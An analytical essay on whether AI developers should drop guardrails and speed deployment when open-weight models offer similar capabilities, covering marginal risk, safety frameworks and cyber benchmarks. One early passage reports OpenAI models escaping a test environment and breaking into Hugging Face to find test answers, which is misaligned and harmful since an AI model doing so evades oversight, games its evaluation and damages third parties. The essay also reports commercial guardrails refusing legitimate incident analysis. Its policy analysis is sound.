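# Whether to remove AI guardrails and speed deployment once a technology is widely available

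## What guardrails do and what "widely available" can mean

A guardrail is any measure that limits harmful use of an AI system. Developers add guardrails because capable AI models are a dual-use technology. A model that can help a company find and fix a hole in its software can also help a thief find the same hole. Guardrails turn away honest users along with dishonest ones, which is harder to justify once another tool offers the same capabilities without guardrails. Some people conclude that developers should then remove the guardrails and release their systems faster. Others answer that guardrails still prevent some harm even when a determined person can get around them.

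In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website is a central store for shared AI models, and worked its way through part of its servers over a weekend. The security staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions to analyse, and they first sent it to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

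*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. But Hugging Face said in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to keep a capable model of their own ready.

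Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skill with refusals reduced and the usual filters off, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. Nobody has shown that the filters would have stopped them, but the episode is no longer a simple example of needless caution. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. As the programme shows, a developer can loosen a guardrail for one customer and leave it in place for everyone else.

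### Weights, and who holds them

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 as it liked because it had the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model learns in training. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the resulting weights are files that anyone who has them can copy.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights. Users send requests to the developer's computers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and only the answers come back. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and change them.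 (Most such models are not "open source" in the full sense, because their developers keep back the training data and code.)

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which deters many casual misusers, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already saved. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. The paper cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

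There are several levels of access between a model that only its developer can use and one that anyone can download. A developer may offer only a finished app, an API that other software can call, or an API through which customers can also retrain the model for their own purposes. Developers have recently added finer levels. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. Anthropic can keep adjusting who gets Mythos 5 for as long as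 it hosts the model, whereas Z.ai lost control over access to GLM-5.3 once people downloaded the weights.

### The kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ in where they sit, and this decides who controls them and whether anyone can put them back.

| Guardrail | Who controls it | Can the developer restore it after removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | The developer, until the weights are public; then anyone able to retrain them | Hosted: yes, by returning to a model that never learned the material. Downloaded: no |
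| Trained refusals | The developer, until the weights are public; then anyone who holds a copy | Hosted: yes, by retraining or going back a version. Downloaded: only in new versions, which users can ignore |
| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Hosted: yes, quickly. Downloaded: no |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Whoever runs the model | Hosted: yes, for future use. Downloaded: no |
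| Identity checks and approved-user lists | Whoever runs the model | Hosted: yes, for future use. Downloaded: no |

Filters can send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 does this with certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests, sending them to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse, though filters take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Monitoring lets a host cut off malicious users, but some misuse is hard to spot, and enforcement can also cut off legitimate safety researchers.

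A self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 has none of this outer layer, only the refusals that Z.ai trained into it. In the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws but stated no such purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the cyber and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The cyber results for GLM-5.2 are compatible if its refusals respond mainly to wording that announces bad intent, in which case they would stop only users careless enough to state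 their motive. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also remove the trained refusals.

Leaving material out of a model's training data works better than adding defences afterwards once people can download the model. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective than those defences at resisting harmful retraining. It seems to work best on broad fields of knowledge rather than narrow behaviours, and it may also remove some useful abilities.

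So "removing a guardrail" covers decisions of very different weight. A host that relaxes a filter on Monday and sees trouble on Tuesday can switch it back on, although it cannot take back Monday's answers. A developer that publishes weights gives up monitoring, user bans and withdrawal permanently, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

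### Four meanings of "available"

People who call a capability widely available may mean that the knowledge is in print, that a tool exists, that the tool is cheap, or that the people of concern can use it well. The claims get stronger in that order, and people often cite evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one.

Printed knowledge is widely available only in the weakest sense. Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained on virology papers may give better help with harmful biology, even though the papers are already in libraries. Leaving the papers out of training makes little sense unless questioning a model trained on them is more useful than reading them.

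A widely available tool may not be able to do the task in question, so it has to be tested on that task. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%, as Baptista and Chen reported. US and UK government institutes also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. The claim that open models can already hack may therefore hold for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. The answer also changes over time, since AISI measured a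 lag of only four to seven months between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks.

The cost of using a model depends on how a person gets access to it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what a developer has released and what people can in practice use. It puts the cost of the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at no less than $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 at about $256,000, before servers and electricity. Paying by use is far cheaper. At developers' advertised prices, AISI put one long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those prices are for a service run by the developer, who can monitor use and refuse requests. Running a large model privately, without that monitoring, is much more expensive, though smaller models can run on a personal computer.

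For safety, the most important meaning of "widely available" is that the people of concern can use the tool well. This is also the hardest to establish. Hugging Face had specialist engineers and its own infrastructure, but a reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations without a costly server were simply exposed. Attackers also differ in skill and resources. A sophisticated adversary, such as a state or an expert criminal group, can obtain or build what it needs, while an opportunistic misuser causes harm only when it is easy. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Easy interfaces narrow this gap because, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, they help malicious people with little technical skill as well as everyone else.

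It helps to ask whether a particular user has a substitute, meaning another tool that gives them the same capability for a particular purpose, rather than whether the technology is available in general. Hugging Face's analysts had a substitute in GLM-5.2 when they were reading an attack log, but the same model may not be a substitute for a bored teenager.

### Removing a guardrail is not the same as deploying faster

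People who argue from a technology's wide availability tend to recommend both removing guardrails and speeding up release, as if one followed from the other. Hugging Face's trouble was entirely with guardrails. The commercial models it tried were already on the market, so an earlier launch would not have helped.

Removing guardrails can even slow deployment. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had found a way past Fable's cyber guardrails. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own guardrails, as Forlini reports. Both companies needed convincing guardrails to release their models quickly.

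Publishing a model's weights joins the two decisions, because it puts the model in more hands and removes the host's guardrails in a single step. This is one reason arguments about hosted models do not apply directly to open-weight ones.

### Marginal risk, absolute risk and three possible outcomes

Absolute risk is the total harm to expect from a kind of misuse, whatever tools people use. Marginal risk is the harm that a particular release adds beyond a baseline, such as the tools people already have. The baseline has to be stated because the same model can add a great deal to what a novice could do with a search engine and nothing to what an expert could do with GLM-5.2.

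The availability argument concerns marginal risk, which can be small even when absolute risk is large and growing. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can compound. If there are initially 100 attacks a year and each of five successive releases raises the number by 5%, the total reaches about 128 a year, although each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

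Measuring marginal risk also means working out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that criminals attack 100 hospitals a year while a hosted model refuses to help them. The developer removes the guardrail, and by the end of the first year investigators have traced 20 attacks to the model. Those attacks could be any of the following:

- Added harm: the 20 attackers are opportunists who would otherwise have done nothing.
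- Displaced harm: they would have attacked anyway, in the same year, with a downloaded model.
- Earlier harm: they would have waited for a better open-weight model and attacked in the second year.

To keep the sums short, suppose that each of them attacks only once.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail stays | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Removed, harm added | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Removed, harm displaced | 100 | 100 | 200 |
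| Removed, harm brought forward | 120 | 80 | 200 |

In all three cases, the developer's own records show the same 20 attacks with its model. A count of all attacks in the first year would reveal displacement, because the total would not have risen, but telling added harm from harm that would have happened later anyway takes a second year of data. Real cases will usually mix the three.

Removing a guardrail can add harm even when it seems only to make the harm happen sooner. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If hospitals would have used the extra year to fix the flaws behind 15 of the 20 delayed attacks, keeping the guardrail would have led to 185 attacks over the two years instead of 200. In that case, removing it added 15 attacks and made only five happen sooner.

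## The argument that wide availability makes guardrails pointless

People who call a guardrail pointless because the technology is already widely available are making a claim about displacement. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone who would use the model to cause harm has a substitute.
2. If the model refuses to help them, they will switch to the substitute and cause just as much harm.
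3. The guardrail imposes costs on legitimate users.
4. Therefore, removing the guardrail helps legitimate users and adds no harm.

The conclusion follows only if practically everyone who wants to misuse the model has a substitute and would switch to it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model, 90% of them have a substitute, and 90% of those would switch. Then 810 people cause harm anyway and the guardrail stops the other 190. Someone who accepts these figures can still favour removal, but on the weaker ground that the benefit to legitimate users outweighs the harm those 190 people would do. They would then have to estimate both the benefit and the harm, which the original argument seemed to make unnecessary.

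There is good evidence that guardrails burden legitimate users. Hugging Face's staff could not get leading commercial models to read their attack log. Guardrails also cost money because they use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

But wide availability makes this burden lighter too. If attackers can switch to a free model, honest users may be able to do the same, as Hugging Face's staff did. A guardrail can seriously burden honest users without hindering attackers only if honest users find it harder to switch. Sometimes they do, since a hospital, for example, may have to get a new model approved by its lawyers and security team. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) mentions reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight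 models. Such a ban would widen the gap, because law-abiding American companies would lose their substitute while criminals who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

### Why faster deployment needs premises of its own

Some people argue for faster deployment as well as fewer guardrails, because defenders and public institutions learn to handle a technology by using it. Nothing in the argument above concerns learning or timing, so this step needs at least three more premises:

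- Defenders would learn things from the new model that they cannot learn from the tools they already have.
- They would put those lessons to use faster than attackers would.
- They would learn more from a release to everyone than from a release to defenders first.

The premise that defenders need the new model to learn from is hard to reconcile with the claim that the capability is already available. Defenders can already practise on a good substitute if one exists, so an early release would teach them little. Without a substitute, they may have a lot to learn from the release, but attackers do not have the capability yet either. The newest closed models are in this second situation, given the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks. The availability argument can justify releasing a model that matches what is on the market, but not a stronger one.

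Whether defenders put lessons to use faster than attackers depends on the kind of harm. The Center for AI Safety thinks that attackers generally have the advantage. It gives the example of a deadly pathogen. AI could help develop a vaccine after someone released it, but many people would die in the meantime. OpenAI is more hopeful about computer security. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. That is a reason to get models to defenders quickly, which developers can do while keeping the guardrails on for everyone else.

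People may learn more about the everyday use of a technology from a general release than from a limited trial. A trial among security companies, for example, cannot show a school how its pupils will use a chatbot. But the school can learn that with a chatbot that refuses to help with hacking, so its need to learn is no reason to remove that guardrail.

### The strongest versions of the argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of marginal risk, already used by engineers in nuclear energy and transport, to open-weight AI. Marginal risk here means the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as web search. An analyst using the paper's framework works through six things: the threat, the risk that exists without the model, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds to the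 risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the estimate. For phishing emails, the analyst would first establish who sends them, how many people they already fool, and how many the spam filters catch. The analyst would then ask whether a downloadable model gets more of them through, whether the filters could catch up, and how sure anyone can be of the answers.

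Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They considered the marginal risk low in some cases, such as automated searches for software flaws, where there was evidence from past waves of digital technology. They also documented drawbacks of guardrails. One research team had to use models without safety filters because it was simulating how people behave, including their toxic speech.

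The paper gives people who want to restrict a model good reason to produce better evidence. It is weaker support for removing a guardrail, because a risk that nobody has measured may still be large. It also dates from early 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences developed, and their view of automated flaw-finding applies poorly to models that can turn a flaw into a working attack.

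Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who co-wrote the paper, made a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can cope when powerful AI spreads, to non-proliferation, which means keeping it in few hands. They argue that restrictions are hard to maintain because knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that a society that depends on a few gatekeepers is badly exposed when one of them fails. They also doubt that a model can reliably recognise misuse, since a persuasive email looks much the same whether a marketer or a fraudster asks for it.

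This version of the argument can hold even if some attackers have no substitute today, because it assumes only that restrictions will eventually fail and that better defences will last. That is a strong reason to invest in spam filters and software repairs, but a weaker reason to remove guardrails from a hosted model, because keeping guardrails seldom gets in the way of improving defences. An email provider can improve its filter while an AI company keeps refusing to write phishing emails, and the refusals may give the provider more time.

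The most prominent recent statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July hosted on Microsoft's website. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X to oppose a potential ban on Chinese models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

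The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders may not be able to see when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry risks too. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software for running open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

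The Center for AI Safety replies that a developer can repair a closed model when someone finds a way past its guardrails, but has very little control over how people use an open one. The letter's signatories oppose a ban on open-weight models, but they do not ask anyone to remove the guardrails from hosted ones. If open-weight models are not banned, defenders can keep using them in place of hosted models, so the guardrails on hosted models will hinder defenders less.

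### The argument in company policy

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability calls for. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of these organisations compared risk with competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

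| Company | What the framework allowed or counted, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
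| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Its thresholds concerned material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions that let them lower a safeguard after finding a model dangerous enough to need it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared the model with existing tools when deciding whether it was dangerous enough to need the safeguard. Suppose that two companies release equally capable models and that either would be enough for an attack. Read literally, Meta's definition would count neither model as critical, because the attack could go ahead with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

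A company can also compare its model with the tools that were available at a fixed date. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices create known biological threats compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that gives novices serious help counts as dangerous on that baseline even if many competitors offer the same help, though it may add nothing when compared with those competitors.

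Other industries rarely justify a risk by comparing it with their competitors' risks. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare systems, but it requires a new one to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Similar reasoning does occur in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

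Anthropic has since dropped its clause. In 2023 the clause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, on the ground that its own contribution to the risk would be small. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains neither the clause nor the commitment to which it was an exception, which was to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

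For help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its present protections whatever its competitors do. Elsewhere it can still argue from marginal risk, but with more scrutiny. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it has to explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
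- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

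OpenAI's exception dates from April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would lower its safeguards in response to another developer only if it met four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
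4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds that the company will share information to support the claim that it is still more protective. So OpenAI doesn't go as far as the argument does. A competitor with no guardrails would give it grounds to relax its own, but not to remove them altogether. However, OpenAI could easily be more protective than such a competitor, so most of the restraint would come from the condition about overall risk.

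When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have released and the public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this judgement, so a competitor's release could influence which safeguards it considers sufficient without OpenAI announcing publicly that it had lowered them.

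OpenAI was still using the framework in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in May. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to the Astra model on 1 September.

### Whether misusers would switch

Removing a company's guardrails could add misuse even if a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker guardrails. Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for the removal to add none: misusers know about the competitor's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models. Their brief gives reasons to doubt each condition but no measurements.

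People who follow AI know which models have weak guardrails, so they can easily overestimate how many others know. Someone planning a crime may know only the most famous chatbot. If it refuses, they may give up or keep struggling with a poor tool, but if its developer lifts the guardrail, they get a capable tool without searching. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment publicly, but misusers would also learn from the announcement that its guardrails had become weaker and that a competitor's were weaker still.

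Switching costs vary more. Williams and colleagues think they are probably low in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one is a likely exception. Running a large model privately is expensive, and a service that rents out access may monitor its users. People also tend to stick with the tools they already use, so someone who would never install a model may still ask a harmful question in an everyday app.

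Williams and colleagues think the condition least likely to hold is that misusers gain nothing from combining models. Different models have different strengths, so two together may enable more harm than either alone. An attacker could use GLM-5.3, which is good at finding software flaws, to search for them in private, and use a hosted model whose guardrails had been removed only for the harder step of exploiting them. The open-weight model makes the hosted model's guardrails more important in this case, because it gives the attacker flaws to exploit.

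These doubts matter most for opportunistic misusers and least for sophisticated adversaries. The availability argument therefore works best for measures that only skilled people would try to defeat, such as security against the theft of model weights. A group able to break into an AI company and run what it stole could instead download a free model of equal ability. Google DeepMind's clause on security levels covers this case. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how to secure its weights. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same for other safeguards.

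### What a company would have to verify

A company that wants to rely on the argument has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues see room for error in each.

A company making this argument must first show that its competitor's model has reached the dangerous level of capability. Developers find this hard to determine even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may be exaggerated or come from tests that are not comparable. If the company overestimates the competitor's model, it will lower its guardrails even though people cannot get the same dangerous capability from the competitor.

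Next, the company must show that its competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests the finished product may miss measures taken before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. If the company overlooks some of its competitor's safeguards, it may lower its own guardrails below the competitor's while believing it is only matching them.

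Open-weight models make both of these checks easier. Anyone can download one and test what it does and refuses to do, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Closed models are harder to check, although companies sometimes cooperate. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own guardrails would not meaningfully increase total risk. This is difficult even with an open-weight competitor, because the increase depends on who would switch and what they would do. The company must also decide how large an increase counts as meaningful. OpenAI's framework refers to a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's old clause to a "small" one, but neither gave a figure. Williams and colleagues add that a company has reasons to underestimate the increase, since it is likely to think well of its own safeguards and badly of its competitors', and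 lower safeguards save it money.

### Accidents and other harm without a misuser

The availability argument concerns people who set out to cause harm. Models also cause harm that nobody intended, for instance by giving bad medical advice, worsening a user's delusions or helping with a suicide attempt. The people at risk are not looking for a dangerous model, so it makes no difference whether they could find one elsewhere. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase as more people use models without adequate guardrails.

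Suppose an unguarded chatbot seriously harms 10 in every million users a year, and a guardrail cuts this to 1. Company A has a million users and no guardrail. Company B has five million users and a guardrail that some users find irritating.

| | Harmed at A | Harmed at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps its guardrail | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B keeps it, and a million users leave for A | 20 | 4 | 24 |
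| B removes it because A has none | 10 | 50 | 60 |

A guardrail can increase accidents if it drives people to a less careful competitor, which is a good reason to make guardrails less irritating. But in this example, removing the guardrail is worse unless all of B's users would otherwise leave for A. A would then have six million users, and the total would again be 60.

The argument also fails for loss of control, in which a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. Adding a second model with the same risk nearly doubles the chance of at least one event, to 1.99% if the two are independent. The first developer's recklessness does not make the second model safer. If both models escaped, they might also interact and make the outcome worse.

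### When an absolute standard costs more than it protects

An absolute standard requires a developer to keep the risk from its own models below a fixed level, whatever others do. Defenders of the marginal approach reply that such a standard can burden the developer without reducing the total risk. Anthropic gives this as its reason for rewriting its policy. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. In July 2026 Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

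The reply is strongest when the standard demands a large sacrifice, such as a long pause, and competitors can quickly take the company's customers. It is weaker for a filter that a company has already built and can afford to run, because keeping the filter does not force the company out of research or the market. Williams and colleagues also note that a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation.

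When several companies reason this way, each may still be responsible for the harm that results. Williams and colleagues compare them to asbestos mines. A worker spends his career at five mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that he would have become ill without that mine, but courts in some countries would still hold every operator liable. An AI company that lowers a guardrail because its competitors have none could face a similar claim, and it would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable if it had built the guardrail to prevent that harm.

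## How to check whether the capability is really available

A company can check a claim of availability in four steps:

1. Name the exact harmful task that the guardrail should prevent.
2. Find the best substitute for that task.
3. Test the substitute on the task.
4. Work out who could get the substitute and run it, at what cost and with what skill.

Naming the task matters because a model can be very good at one part of a crime and poor at the next. Hacking, for example, includes finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack) and working through a whole company network. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them.

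CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of how to test a possible substitute. Staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, since Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results. They checked their setup by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. They also used versions of the American models without the outer filters, so that a blocked request would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April 2026 to selected defenders only.

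| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models at mathematics, but at writing exploits it scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 and well under half as high as Mythos Preview. Someone who judged it by its mathematics would have badly overestimated its usefulness for hacking.

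A developer's own claims cannot replace independent testing. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 an unpublished software test, whose answers no model could have learned in training, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

### Short tasks and long attacks

Even a test on the right subject can mislead if it covers only a small part of the job. In its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task. It also tested them in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it.

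GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks. On the range, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped further, from level with Opus 4.5 on the short tasks to below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading hacking model even when it was new.

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model has one chance at each of 32 steps. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it completes the attack in about 52% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 19%. Real models can often retry a failed step, so the true effect is smaller. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence, because it had few ranges and could not tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

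The price of an attack also depends on the task. For short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. On the same basis, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so the real costs may differ. Harder tasks cost far more. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker still has to set up a website containing the exploit and get Firefox users to visit it, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

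### Why estimates of the lag differ

If no substitute exists today, the next question is how soon one is likely to appear. Researchers estimate this from the lag between closed and open-weight models. They score an open-weight model, find the closed model that reached about the same score earlier, and count the time between the two.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. On general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,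 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from Moonshot, was only 64 days behind on general ability when its weights came out on 4 November.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general but about four and a half months behind at attacking simulated networks. The cyber lag can also be the shorter one. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general and four in cyber, since CAISI found it level with a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model at cyber tasks.

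Researchers also use different start and end dates when they measure the lag. Faisal's figure of four and a half months ends in October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service. It would be nearly five months if it ended on the day people could download the weights. Raschka counts to the release of the weights, but only from when a closed model goes on public sale, and a company may have had an equally good model in private for some time before that.

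The lag also grows between open-weight releases. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ban on Chinese models would therefore almost double the lag for American companies that obeyed it.

A company considering whether to remove a filter on exploit-writing needs an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in that specific skill, measured to the day their weights become public. Knowing that they lag by two months in general ability is of little use for this decision.

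### Mythos 5 and the two Kimi models

In July 2026, the public could not download a model as good as the best American ones at attacking a company network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was a few days from open-weight release. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

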